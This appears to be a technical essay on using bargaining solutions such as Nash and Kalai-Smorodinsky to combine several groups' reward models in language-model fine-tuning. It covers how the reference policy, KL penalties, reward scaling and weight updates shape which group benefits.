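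The first two rows agree because the acceptable part of the frontier is a straight line, and both rules pick its midpoint. In general the two rules differ. Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, rescales two-party problems so that each party's largest gain is 1, and proves that the two solutions are never more than about 0.37 apart. They are furthest apart when the frontier has a corner where party 2 gets its full gain and party 1 gets half of its own. Nash selects that corner, while Kalai-Smorodinsky gives each party two thirds of its largest gain. Maximising the sum of the rescaled gains can end up 0.71 away from either solution, in a case where it gives one party everything and the other almost nothing. So a developer's choice to use a bargaining solution rather than maximise the sum can matter more than which of the two solutions they pick.

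### Rules that ignore the reference

The last row of the table covers three rules that ignore the reference policy. The equal sum gives B a total of 1.4 and the other responses 1 each. The worst-off rule on raw rewards maximises the smaller of the two expected rewards, which is highest at B. The product of raw rewards is also highest at B, at 0.49. Under all three rules, party 1 gets 0.70, 0.04 less than under the reference policy.

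Garrido-Merchán describes bargaining as multi-objective optimisation with a reference point, and each solution as a way of reducing several objectives to one number. In those terms, the raw product is the Nash solution and the raw worst-off rule is the egalitarian solution, both with (0, 0) as the disagreement point. Both rules therefore use whatever outcome happens to score zero on the reward scale as the status quo.

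Something similar happens with real data. *Maximin Relative Improvement* predicts the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from their age, which is about ten times more informative for the non-white group. A rule that minimises the largest shortfall from each group's own best predictor gives non-white workers 82 percent of their possible improvement over the baseline, but its predictions for white workers are worse than the baseline by 74 percent of their possible improvement. Equalising the fraction of possible improvement that each group receives gives both groups 57 percent.

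B could still be the right answer. The rewards in the example are symmetric between the parties, and B treats them identically. Party 1 does better under the bargaining solutions only because the reference already gives A three times as often as C. Anyone who regards that imbalance as an accident of the training data has a reason to prefer B. The bargaining solutions guarantee that neither party does worse than under the reference, which matters if the reference has some legitimacy as a starting point.

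### The weights that the Nash solution implies

Maximising a product of positive gains is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms. The derivative of $\log g_i$ is $1/g_i$, so a small change in the policy improves the Nash objective exactly when it improves

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{g_i}\,u_i.$$

Because the feasible set is convex, the Nash outcome also maximises this weighted sum when the weights are fixed at their values at that outcome. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, derived weights of this kind for combining the gradients of several tasks. *Nash Gradient Aggregation as Risk Budgeting* (2026) generalises them to $b_i/g_i$, where a larger budget $b_i$ gives task $i$ more bargaining power. With equal budgets, parties that gain less get more weight.

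In the example, the reciprocals of the gains are 17.5 and 7.5, which normalise to weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If party 2 had twice party 1's budget, perhaps because it has twice as many members, party 2 would get two thirds of its largest gain and party 1 would get one third of its own. The outcome would then be (0.778, 0.518).

Computing these weights once and putting them into an ordinary KL-penalised sum fails, because A and B tie at these weights and keep the reference's odds of three to one, as in the previous section. The outcome is (0.792, 0.293) at β = 1 and (0.921, 0.179) at β = 0.1, and it tends to (0.925, 0.175) as β approaches zero. Party 2 loses at every β, when it should have gained 0.133.

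The weights give only the slope of the frontier at the solution, which is the same all along the segment from A to B. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian outcomes all lie on this segment, so all three imply weights of 0.7 and 0.3. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of bargaining between agents who cannot communicate, Treutlein (2023) states the general result that every Pareto optimal point maximises some weighted sum, but every point on a flat piece of the frontier may maximise the same sum.

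The same difficulty affects a method for the egalitarian rule. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds the policy that is best for the worst-off objective by searching for the weights that minimize the highest attainable weighted sum, which is a convex problem. Applied to gains in the example, the search stops at weights of 0.7 and 0.3, where the highest attainable sum is 0.08. This is the egalitarian gain, but a developer still has to find the mixture that achieves it.

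When β is small, the outcome near a tie is also very sensitive to the weights. At β = 0.01, a weight of 0.65 on party 1 gives (0.706, 0.686), and a weight of 0.70 gives (0.925, 0.175). A weight of about 0.682 gives the Nash outcome.

The failure is this sharp partly because there is only one prompt. With thousands of prompts, each with its own rewards, the frontier consists of thousands of short segments. A tie on one prompt then barely affects the averages, and fixed weights with a small β can come close to the Nash outcome. But the developer has to know the right weights, which depend on gains that nobody knows until training has finished.

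### Updating the weights during training

The remedy is to recompute the weights as the gains change. A language model could do this with the procedure below, which combines published components with the fixed reference and starting rule derived above.

1. Sample responses from the reference policy on a fixed set of prompts and score them with each party's reward model. The averages are the disagreement utilities $d_i$.
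2. Train briefly with starting weights that give every party a positive gain.
3. Estimate each party's current gain on the same prompts, and set its weight proportional to one over that gain.
4. Train for a small number of steps toward the new weighted sum, within the KL limit.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the gains settle.

Step 2 is necessary because every gain is zero at the reference, so the reciprocals do not exist. The covariance formula from the previous section supplies a starting point. For a small move away from the reference, party $i$'s gain is proportional to $\sum_j K_{ij}w_j$, where $K$ is the covariance matrix of the parties' rewards under the reference. Requiring each weight to be proportional to one over the gain then gives

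$$\sum_j K_{ij}\,w_j=\frac{1}{w_i}\quad\text{for every } i,$$

up to an overall factor. Navon and colleagues solve an equation of the same form, with inner products of task gradients in place of covariances. For two parties the answer is simple: each weight is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of that party's reward. In the example these weights are 0.524 and 0.476, and both parties gain at first. A party whose rewards vary less therefore no longer loses influence for that reason.

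The developer would be wrong to keep those starting weights, because as β approaches zero they select B, which leaves party 1 at 0.70. Treutlein objects for the same reason to normalising each party's utility, for instance by its variance, and then adding, because maximising the sum may leave some parties worse off than with no deal.

Steps 3 and 4 correct errors in either direction. Suppose the policy gives A 20 percent of the time and B the rest. The gains are 0.02 and 0.22, so party 1's weight rises to 0.92 and training moves toward A. If the policy gives A 40 percent of the time, the gains are equal, so the weights are too, and training moves toward B. The two effects balance when the policy gives A 32 percent of the time. Small training steps matter because fully retraining for each new set of weights would make the policy jump back and forth between A and B.

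Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, handle such jumps by turning a non-linear combination of objectives into a series of weighted sums, solving each one, and averaging the resulting policies. The average can lie in the middle of a flat segment even if each of the averaged policies lies at an end. Their practical version averages the weights instead, which they say can be more stable, but it would have the sensitivity described above whenever β is small.

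Fixed weights would be risky even if they were right at the start of training. Lu and Jiang (2026) show in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* that the covariance between an objective and the combined score can switch sign as the policy changes, so an objective may improve early in training and get worse later.

Unlike the procedure above, Navon and colleagues' own method, Nash-MTL, uses the model's *current* parameters as its disagreement point, so each update is a new bargain and the disagreement point moves with training. In the example, a long series of tiny bargains of this kind, with distance measured by KL divergence, starts at the reference and ends near (0.81, 0.44), compared with (0.797, 0.473) for a single bargain. Neither party loses along the way, but each party's gains become part of its fallback in the next bargain, so the result depends on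 the order in which improvements occur.

The fixed-reference version also takes less compute, because it needs only one number per party (the current gain) and a single gradient of the combined reward, whereas Nash-MTL needs a separate gradient for every task. Navon and colleagues cut Nash-MTL's running time by a factor of up to about ten on a quantum chemistry benchmark by updating the task weights only once every several steps, though performance dropped noticeably in some cases.

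### What becomes of β

When a bargain is measured from the reference policy, β is no longer needed to protect the parties. Developers can use it for its original purposes of keeping the text coherent and the reward models reliable. There are three places to put it.

The cleanest option is to limit the feasible set by KL divergence, so that the parties bargain only over policies within a given divergence of the reference. The disagreement point does not change. The Nash policy then has the usual exponential form, but the calculation determines the weights and the effective β.

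| KL limit | Nash outcome | Implied weights | Equal sum at the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.109 | (0.776, 0.382) | 0.54, 0.46 | (0.730, 0.432) |
| 0.474 | (0.807, 0.436) | 0.59, 0.41 | (0.718, 0.542) |
| 0.624 | (0.797, 0.473) | 0.70, 0.30 | (0.714, 0.573) |

The unrestricted Nash solution lies at a divergence of 0.624, so raising the limit above that changes nothing. A limit below 0.624 removes the tie, and a KL-penalised sum with exactly the right weights and β would then give the same policy. Party 1 does slightly worse with a limit of 0.624 than with a limit of 0.474, even though the looser limit gives the parties more options. This is the failure of monotonicity that led Kalai and Smorodinsky to replace one of Nash's conditions.

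A developer can instead keep the penalty as a separate term and maximise $\sum_i\log g_i-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$. No party can end below the reference, because the logarithm falls without limit as a gain approaches zero. The coefficient β now weighs divergence against proportional changes in gains, and doubling any party's gain adds $\log 2$ to the sum whatever the units. A value of β tuned for a weighted sum therefore does not carry over. In the example, β must be about 9.5 to match the KL limit of 0.109, but only 0.2 with the equal sum.

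The third possibility is to subtract the penalty from each party's own utility, as Xiong and Singh do with each objective. Bargaining over $u_i-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ leaves the disagreement point unchanged, since the reference policy has zero divergence from itself. It also guarantees more than the other two possibilities, because every party must gain at least β times the divergence. However, the solution again depends on the units of each party's utility. If one party's rewards double but the penalty does not, the penalty counts half as much relative to that party's rewards.

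### Constants and scales

Preference comparisons do not determine the zero point of any party's reward scale, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes, so a sound rule for combining the parties' rewards should not depend on that zero point.

Suppose party 1's reward model reports every score 5 points higher. The equal sum still selects B, because the totals for all three responses rise by the same amount. The other two rules that ignore the reference, the worst-off rule and the raw product, both switch to C. The worst-off rule does so to help party 2, because party 1 now scores at least 5 on every response. C is party 1's least favourite response, and comparisons could not have revealed the 5-point shift that led to its selection.

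Subtracting the reference reward cancels any constant added to a reward, so the three bargaining solutions do not change. The constant can differ between prompts, as long as the developer averages the policy's reward and the reference reward over the same prompts. Some convention of this kind is unavoidable. Xiong and Singh's theory, for example, fixes each reward's expected value under a known base policy.

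Multiplying one party's rewards by a positive number can change the outcome under the equal sum and the egalitarian solution, but not under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, which are scale invariant. If party 1's rewards triple, A scores 3 and B scores 2.8 in the equal sum, so the rule switches from B to A and party 2 gets nothing. The egalitarian solution instead gives party 1 less, because its recorded gains are now larger, and the outcome in the original units goes from (0.82, 0.42) to (0.79, 0.49).

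A party whose labellers choose more consistently therefore gains influence under a weighted sum, as in the previous section, but loses influence under the egalitarian rule. Its influence stays the same under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, provided that the greater consistency multiplies all of the party's rewards by the same factor.

That proviso is a real limitation. Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025) note in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* that both solutions can move when a transformation preserves the ranking of outcomes but not the relative distances between them, and that learning rewards from human comparisons is one possible source of such distortion. Suppose party 1's reward model gives B 0.49 instead of 0.7, with A and C unchanged. The ranking is the same, but B now appears to be a poor compromise for party 1. The Nash solution raises the share of A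 from 32 to 46 percent, and party 2's expected reward falls from 0.473 to 0.377. A party could also benefit from exaggerating how much it dislikes compromises.

Gupta and colleagues prove that no method can find either the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in general if it knows only the direction in which each party would most like to move. Their alternative uses only those directions and each party's distance from its preferred state, and this kind of distortion does not affect it. However, it assumes a shared space in which those distances are meaningful, and it is not obvious what that space should be for responses in natural language. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions require less information than a weighted sum does, but they still need reward models that get relative intensities right.

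### When gains are small or absent

If the reference is already Pareto optimal, any change that helps one party hurts the other, so the bargaining rules return the reference. In the example, this would happen if the reference gave A 75 percent of the time, B 25 percent and C never. The actual reference can be improved for both parties because it sometimes gives A and sometimes C, and both parties prefer B to an even mixture of those two.

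When some parties can gain over the reference policy and others cannot, the Nash product is zero for every acceptable policy and cannot be used to rank them. Treutlein notes that, by convexity, if each of several parties can gain without making anyone worse off, then all of them can gain at once. A developer can therefore bargain among those parties while ensuring that the rest do at least as well as under the reference policy.

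A party's weight is hard to estimate accurately when its gain is positive but small. At the Nash solution, party 1 gains 0.057. With 100 scored responses from the reference policy and 100 from the trained policy, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.041. Raising the estimate by one standard error lowers party 1's weight from 0.70 to 0.58, while lowering it by the same amount raises the weight to 0.89. With 10,000 responses from each policy, the range narrows to between 0.69 and 0.72.

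Errors in estimating a gain do not average out in its reciprocal, because underestimating the gain raises the reciprocal by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this kind of bias as the main obstacle to optimising concave functions of several expected rewards. It gives an estimator that reduces the bias enough to restore the usual rate, at which halving the error takes about four times as many samples.

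An estimated gain can also be negative, and then the logarithm does not exist. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* replaces each gain inside the logarithm with a smooth positive substitute,

$$\tfrac{1}{\kappa}\log\!\big(1+e^{\kappa g}\big),$$

plus a small constant. The substitute is close to $g$ when $\kappa g$ is large. The optimiser uses $\kappa=5$ for its own losses, but that value would be a poor choice for the example, where the gains are around 0.1. A gain of 0.057 would become 0.169, the objective would peak at B, and party 1 would again fall below the reference. With $\kappa=100$ the substitute is accurate at the Nash solution. A developer therefore has to choose $\kappa$ with the size of the expected gains in mind, and should check the floor separately at the end.

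Kalai-Smorodinsky has a similar problem because it divides by each party's largest possible gain. The error bound in *Maximin Relative Improvement* is inversely proportional to the smallest of these gains. The rule also requires an estimate of every party's ideal payoff, which for a language model could mean an extra training run per party.

### More than two parties

The Nash solution extends to any number of parties without modification, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does not. As *Maximin Relative Improvement* explains, Roth showed in 1979 that no rule for more than two parties satisfies all four conditions that single out Kalai-Smorodinsky in the two-party case.

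Maximising the smallest fraction is still possible, but it can leave more than one outcome to choose from. Suppose parties 1 and 2 want opposite things, and the most they can both get is half of their largest gains. Party 3 cares only about formatting, which does not affect the other two. The smallest fraction is one half whether party 3 gets 50 percent of its largest gain or all of it, so both outcomes satisfy the rule, even though the second is better for party 3 and no worse for the others.

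The standard repair, which Imai proposed in 1983, is to maximise the smallest fraction first, then the second smallest, and so on. This gives party 3 everything it wants and restores Pareto optimality, but the solution then satisfies only a weaker monotonicity condition. *Maximin Relative Improvement* adopts this repair but leaves open how to compute it efficiently as the number of groups grows. With many parties, this is a practical reason to prefer the Nash solution, because its weights depend only on the gains.

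### One bargain or many

The example so far has one prompt, but a deployed model answers many, so the developer has to decide whether the parties bargain separately on each prompt or once over their average rewards across prompts.

Suppose two prompts occur equally often. Each has a response P that party 1 prefers and a response Q that party 2 prefers, and the reference policy gives each response half the time. The first prompt matters mostly to party 1, with P worth 1 to party 1 and Q worth 0.2 to party 2. The stakes are reversed on the second prompt, where P is worth 0.2 to party 1 and Q is worth 1 to party 2. On both prompts, each party gets 0 from the response it does not prefer.

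| | Party 1 | Party 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, first prompt | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Reference, second prompt | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Reference, average | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Always P on the first prompt and Q on the second, average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The reference policy is Pareto optimal on each prompt alone, so bargaining over each prompt separately leaves it unchanged. A single bargain over both prompts lets the parties trade concessions. Party 2 concedes on the first prompt and party 1 concedes on the second. Each party loses 0.1 on the prompt it cares little about and gains 0.5 on the one it cares a lot about, so both averages rise by 0.2. All three bargaining solutions select this outcome.

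Treutlein explains why such trades work. If the rate at which one party's utility can be exchanged for the other's differs between two places, both can benefit from a shift toward one party in the first place and toward the other party in the second. On the first prompt, party 1 gains five units for each unit that party 2 gives up, and on the second the rate is reversed. Pareto optimality therefore requires one set of weights across all prompts. Bargaining separately on each prompt generally implies different weights on different prompts, so it misses trades that would benefit both parties.

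A single bargain can leave some members of a party worse off even when the party gains on average. A member of party 1 who asks only the second kind of question loses 0.1. The bargain also depends on comparing each party's stakes across prompts, and scale invariance does not correct for a reward model that exaggerates a party's stakes on only some of them. A developer can compromise by limiting how much a party may lose on particular kinds of prompt. If the limit is 0.05 on either prompt, for example, the policy gives the favoured response 75 percent of the time, and each party's average gain is 0.1 instead of 0.2.

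The single bargain also depends on the mix of prompts. If users ask the first kind of question more often than the developer assumed, party 2 concedes more often and benefits less often. If more than five sixths of prompts are of the first kind, party 2 is worse off than under the reference policy. Separate bargains avoid this risk, because a policy that leaves nobody worse off on any single prompt also leaves nobody worse off on any mix of prompts.

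## Derivation: how the choice of reference favours some groups

### Raising one party's fallback

Every bargaining solution in the previous section starts from the reference policy, so a developer who changes the reference also changes the outcome. Thomson (1987) showed in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* that a party never ends up worse off when its disagreement utility rises while the feasible set and the other parties' disagreement utilities stay the same. Bossert (1994), in *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution*, confirms that the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all have this property, called *disagreement-point monotonicity*. With only two parties, a rise in one party's disagreement utility never benefits the other.

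In the example with responses A, B and C, a uniform reference gives each response a third of the time. Each party's fallback is then 0.567, and all three solutions select B, which is worth 0.70 to each party. The reference that gives A 60 percent of the time leads to a Nash outcome of (0.797, 0.473). Swapping the probabilities of A and C in that reference changes the outcome to (0.473, 0.797). Each party's rewards for A, B and C are the same under all three references.

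Moving from the uniform reference to the tilted one raises party 1's fallback and lowers party 2's. We can separate the two effects with a reference that gives A 20 percent of the time, B 77 percent and C 3 percent. This raises party 1's fallback to 0.74 and leaves party 2's at 0.567, and the Nash outcome is (0.749, 0.587). Lowering party 2's fallback to 0.34 then moves the outcome to (0.797, 0.473). Each change lowers party 2's payoff by about 0.113.

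The Nash solution takes the midpoint of the acceptable range for A's share, so we can write that share directly in terms of the reference. If the reference gives A with probability $p_A$ and C with probability $p_C$, the Nash policy gives A with probability

$$a=p_A-1.38\,p_C$$

and B the rest of the time. If the formula gives a negative number and C is not too far ahead of A either, the policy always gives B. The Nash solution therefore ignores a small tilt, but once A is more than 1.38 times as likely as C, each percentage point that the reference moves from C to A adds 2.4 points to A's share. The egalitarian solution has no such threshold. When A leads, it gives A with probability $p_A-p_C$.

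With three or more parties, raising one party's fallback can also help another party. Suppose response X is worth 1 to parties 1 and 3 and nothing to party 2, while Y is worth 1 to party 2 alone. If the reference is worthless to everyone, the Nash solution gives X two thirds of the time. If the reference instead always gives a response worth 0.5 to party 1 and nothing to the others, X's share rises to 79 percent. Party 3 gains 0.12 because it wants the same response as party 1.

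Bossert proves that this cannot happen under the egalitarian solution. When one party's fallback rises, all the others lose the same amount. In this example, parties 2 and 3 would each fall from 0.5 to 0.25. But the proof assumes that a bargain can lower a party's utility even when nobody benefits. If a language model gives X 75 percent of the time, party 3's reward is 0.75, so an ally of the favoured party can still gain.

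### Six candidate references

The table applies the Nash solution to six references that a developer might choose. The numbers for the pretrained model, the last deployed model and the separate models are illustrative assumptions.

| Reference | Assumption in the example | Disagreement point | Nash outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | half of its responses useless, the rest split 60-20-20 | (0.370, 0.170) | (0.700, 0.700) |
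| Supervised fine-tuned model | 60% A, 20% B, 20% C | (0.740, 0.340) | (0.797, 0.473) |
| Last deployed model | trained on the equal sum at β = 0.1 | (0.718, 0.542) | (0.743, 0.600) |
| Uniform policy | a third each | (0.567, 0.567) | (0.700, 0.700) |
| Random draw of favourites | A or C, half the time each | (0.500, 0.500) | (0.700, 0.700) |
| Separate models | each party's own, after costs | (0.770, 0.300) | (0.821, 0.418) |

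A pretrained model favours people whose views and ways of writing are common in its training text. Whose opinions these models reflect is an empirical question, which a later section covers. The model also answers many prompts badly, which lowers everyone's fallback. In the example, once about a third of its responses are useless to both parties, the Nash solution selects B, even though the other responses still favour party 1. The egalitarian solution continues to favour party 1, giving the parties 0.76 and 0.56 when half of the responses are useless.

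Supervised fine-tuning shifts the reference policy's tilt toward whoever wrote or selected the example responses. It also makes the model more useful, so more of any remaining tilt carries over into the bargained outcome. A developer who improves the reference for everyone can therefore make the final outcome less equal.

The last deployed model is the closest to a real status quo, because people keep using it if the developer releases no update. It favours the groups that earlier training served well. In the table, the deployed model came from ordinary training on the equal sum, which left party 1 only 0.022 worse off. But party 1 then enters the next bargain with a weaker fallback, and ends up with 0.743 instead of 0.797. If the deployed model already came from an unrestricted Nash bargain over the same rewards, it is Pareto optimal and a new bargain changes nothing. Whether such inherited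 positions deserve protection is a moral question, which a later section covers.

A uniform policy can favour some groups because its result depends on how we count responses. If A has three interchangeable wordings while B and C have one each, a uniform choice among the five texts gives A 60 percent of the time, exactly as the tilted reference does. Xiao and colleagues also point out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length and that almost all of them are meaningless. Under a uniform policy over all possible texts, each party's fallback would then be roughly its reward for gibberish.

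The developer can avoid the problem of wordings by picking a party at random and using the response that party likes best, but the reference then depends on how we count parties. If party 1 registers as two parties and gets two chances in three, the Nash outcome moves to (0.762, 0.556), even if party 1 still counts as one party in the bargain itself.

Bargaining theory also uses such a draw as a minimum standard. *Midpoint domination* requires a solution to give each party at least what it would get on average from a fair coin toss between the two parties' best acceptable outcomes. From the tilted reference, these outcomes are (0.854, 0.340) and (0.740, 0.607), and their average is (0.797, 0.473), which is the Nash outcome. According to *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, every standard solution meets this requirement when the acceptable outcomes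 form a triangle, as they do here. The egalitarian solution is an exception in this example, because it gives party 2 only 0.42, which is less than 0.473.

The parties could also train separate models. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two parties, perhaps companies or states, who might build one AI system to serve them both. If they cannot agree on its policy, each may obtain its own system, which between states could mean an arms race. Sharing makes sense only when separate models are expensive or competition between them is harmful, since otherwise each party in the example would get 1 from its own model. Using separate models as the reference favours parties with money, data and computing power.

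### Outside options

Training a separate model differs from the other five candidates because it means leaving the shared project. In the strategic theory of bargaining, the disagreement point is what the parties receive until they agree. The last deployed model fits this definition because it stays in service while the parties argue over its successor. A separate model or another company's product is instead an *outside option*, which is what a party receives if it gives up on agreement and goes elsewhere.

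Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, criticise economists for treating outside options as disagreement payoffs. They predict that an outside option has no effect on the deal unless a bargainer would do better by leaving, because a threat to leave for less than the deal already offers is not credible. In their experiment, this prediction performed well compared with the conventional one. *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options* describes their theoretical result as the Nash solution with each party's outside option as a lower limit.

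In the example, suppose the last deployed model is the tilted reference and party 2 would get a value of 0.30 from its own model after costs.

| Value of party 1's own model | Treated as an outside option | Treated as the disagreement point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | (0.797, 0.473) | (0.821, 0.418) |
| 0.85 | (0.850, 0.350) | (0.861, 0.325) |

If party 1's outside option is worth 0.77, it would not leave, because the shared model gives it 0.797. If the option is worth 0.85, it would leave, so the bargain has to give it exactly 0.85. Using the outside options as the disagreement point gives party 1 more than it needs to stay in both cases and leaves party 2 with less. A developer who wants to keep everyone on a shared model should therefore use the value of separate models to set the minimum each party must receive, and measure gains relative to the model in service. This also limits how much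 a party can gain from an expensive alternative that it would never use. A party may still have an incentive to worsen the other's fallback, as in the threat game that Treutlein describes.

### Preference collapse

The bias that Xiao and colleagues reported in 2024, in which the reference's tilt passes into the trained model, has a simple form when there are two responses. Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference's probability of the first response when only these two are possible, and $p_r$ the probability that people prefer it. At β = 1, the trained model gives the first response with probability

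$$p=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}\,p_r}{p_{\text{ref}}\,p_r+(1-p_{\text{ref}})(1-p_r)}.$$

Suppose 70 percent of people prefer the first of two responses and the reward model captures this perfectly. If the reference produces each response half the time, the trained model produces the first one 70 percent of the time. That figure falls to 50 percent if the reference produces the first response 30 percent of the time, and to 21 percent if it does so 10 percent of the time. A response that is less likely than the other under the reference ends up with a probability below the share of people who prefer it. Preference collapse is the limiting case where the reference probability is 0 or 1 and the reward has no effect.

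Other divergences of the same type do not help, because they leave the factor $p_{\text{ref}}$ in the formula. Stopping training early can reduce the bias, but the training target is still biased. Dropping the penalty causes a different collapse. If 51 percent of people prefer one response, a policy that only maximises reward always gives that response.

To derive the bonus for varied output described earlier, Xiao and colleagues wrote the requirement that the trained policy match the reward model's probabilities as a differential equation, whose solution is $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$, apart from terms that do not affect the optimum. Averaged over responses, this is the policy's *entropy*. The objective becomes

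$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r(x,y)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

and its solution gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. The reference has disappeared, and the entropy term has a fixed coefficient of 1.

The experiments used two open models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, and a public dataset with 112,000 training examples. On OPT-1.3B, the pure version produced barely readable text with a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard training. Fluent text usually has low perplexity. The working version applies the entropy term only to responses whose probability under the reference exceeds a threshold, and keeps a KL-style penalty for the rest.

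To measure the mismatch, they sampled pairs of responses and computed the KL divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's. With the working version, the divergence fell from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B. The Llama result overstates the improvement because it comes from β = 1, where standard training did worst. At β = 0.1, standard training reached 1.53, and the best modified run reached 1.33. In the β = 1 comparison, average length also rose from 108 to 254 and perplexity from 4.82 to 5.64.

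*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) later showed that β controls both the weight of the reference and the sharpness of the final distribution. When the trained model chooses between two responses, the probability of each is proportional to its reference probability times $p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer it. If the reference gives both responses equal probability and 60 percent of people prefer one, the trained model gives that response 98 percent of the time at β = 0.1. A developer who lowers β to reduce the reference's bias therefore magnifies the majority's preference.

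*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that developers commonly add the KL term to preserve variety. It also cites a 2023 paper by Wang and others, which found that models trained with this term can express a limited range of political views and attributed this to the term itself. Another option is to remove the reference from training, which *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls a natural reaction because training then depends on the model's own preference between two responses rather than on its change from the reference. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that a KL distance to a reference policy is still the most popular regulariser as of 2026.

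Matching the distribution of preferences is not a bargaining standard. In the example, each party gets 0.576 under matching, but would get 0.70 if the model always gave B. Both parties prefer that policy, although it is a collapse by the matching standard because A and C disappear. Xiao and colleagues want matching only where no single answer is correct and the response depends on opinion. In those cases, variety may have a value that the parties' rewards leave out. If both parties value seeing a range of views, their reward functions should include it, and the bargain would then take it into account.

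### Several references at once

If no single reference is acceptable to everyone, a developer might let each party nominate one. But the parties cannot all keep the fallbacks they get from their own nominations. If party 1 nominates the tilted reference and party 2 nominates its mirror image, each could claim a fallback of 0.74. No policy gives both parties more than 0.70, so (0.74, 0.74) lies outside the feasible set. The developer therefore has to merge the references into one policy before the bargain starts.

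Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, derive the exact solution for training with a separate KL penalty toward each reference. If reference $\pi_k$ has weight $v_k$ and the weights add up to one, the trained policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\Big(\prod_k \pi_k(y\mid x)^{v_k}\Big)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The separate penalties are therefore equivalent to one penalty toward a weighted geometric mean of the references. With the KL divergences reversed, so that the penalty measures how far each reference lies from the trained policy, the effective reference is the ordinary weighted average, $\sum_k v_k\pi_k$.

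When the tilted reference and its mirror image have equal weights, both methods cancel the tilt and the Nash solution selects B. The methods differ when one reference excludes a response. Suppose party 1 nominates a model that gives A 80 percent of the time, B 20 percent and C never, while party 2 nominates the same mirror image as before.

| Merged reference | A, B, C | Disagreement point | Nash outcome |
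|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 67%, 33%, 0% | (0.900, 0.233) | (0.900, 0.233) |
| Ordinary average | 50%, 20%, 30% | (0.640, 0.440) | (0.726, 0.640) |

The geometric mean gives zero probability to any response that at least one reference excludes. Here it leaves a mixture of A and B that is already Pareto optimal, so bargaining cannot improve party 2's position. A very small probability has nearly the same effect as zero. If party 1's model gave C once in a million responses, the geometric mean would give it only about 0.1 percent of the time. The party with the more extreme reference thus gains something close to a veto before bargaining begins. The ordinary average keeps every response that any reference gives, and each nominee affects the disagreement point only in proportion to its weight.

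This protection comes with a weaker statistical guarantee. Aminian and colleagues prove a bound on the shortfall in the penalised objective. With $n$ comparisons, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for the geometric mean, but only to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the average. A developer can avoid the trade-off by using the average only to compute the disagreement point and choosing the training penalty separately. Choosing the weights $v_k$ is still a fairness decision, because they determine how much each party's nominee contributes to the status quo.

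### References that move during training

Some methods replace the reference during training. Suppose the developer trains toward a fixed weighted sum $s$, adopts the result as the new reference and repeats. Each round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{s/\beta}$, so $n$ rounds at coefficient $\beta$ give the same policy as one round at $\beta/n$. In the example with equal weights, party 1 loses less than 0.002 in the first round at $\beta = 1$. After ten rounds, the policy is the same as after one round at $\beta = 0.1$, and party 1 has lost 0.022. The policy gradually shifts from A, which the original reference favoured, to B, even though each round stays close to its own reference.

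He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, propose a compromise that penalises divergence from both the initial model $\pi_0$ and the current model $\pi_t$. They show that this is equivalent to using a single reference proportional to $\pi_0^{\,v}\,\pi_t^{\,1-v}$. In their test of helpfulness, adding the second penalty to PPO raised the average reward from 9.07 to 9.52, and a judge model preferred the new responses to those of ordinary PPO 58.5 percent of the time. These are averages, so they do not show which users gained.

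The closed form implies that if the reward stays fixed and each round reaches its optimum, the policies converge to the one that a fixed reference would give at coefficient $v\beta$. With $v=0.5$ and $\beta=0.2$, the limit is again the $\beta=0.1$ policy. Any positive $v$ therefore preserves some of the initial model's tilt, while at $v=0$ only the responses with the highest weighted sum remain in the limit.

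Moving the reference has a different effect when each round is a bargain. Raiffa proposed such a procedure in the 1950s. The parties start at the disagreement point, move to the midpoint between their best acceptable outcomes, treat that midpoint as the new disagreement point, and repeat. From the uniform reference, each party's utility rises from 0.567 to 0.662, then to 0.689, and approaches 0.70. From the tilted reference, the first midpoint is the Nash outcome, so the procedure stops there and party 1 keeps its early advantage.

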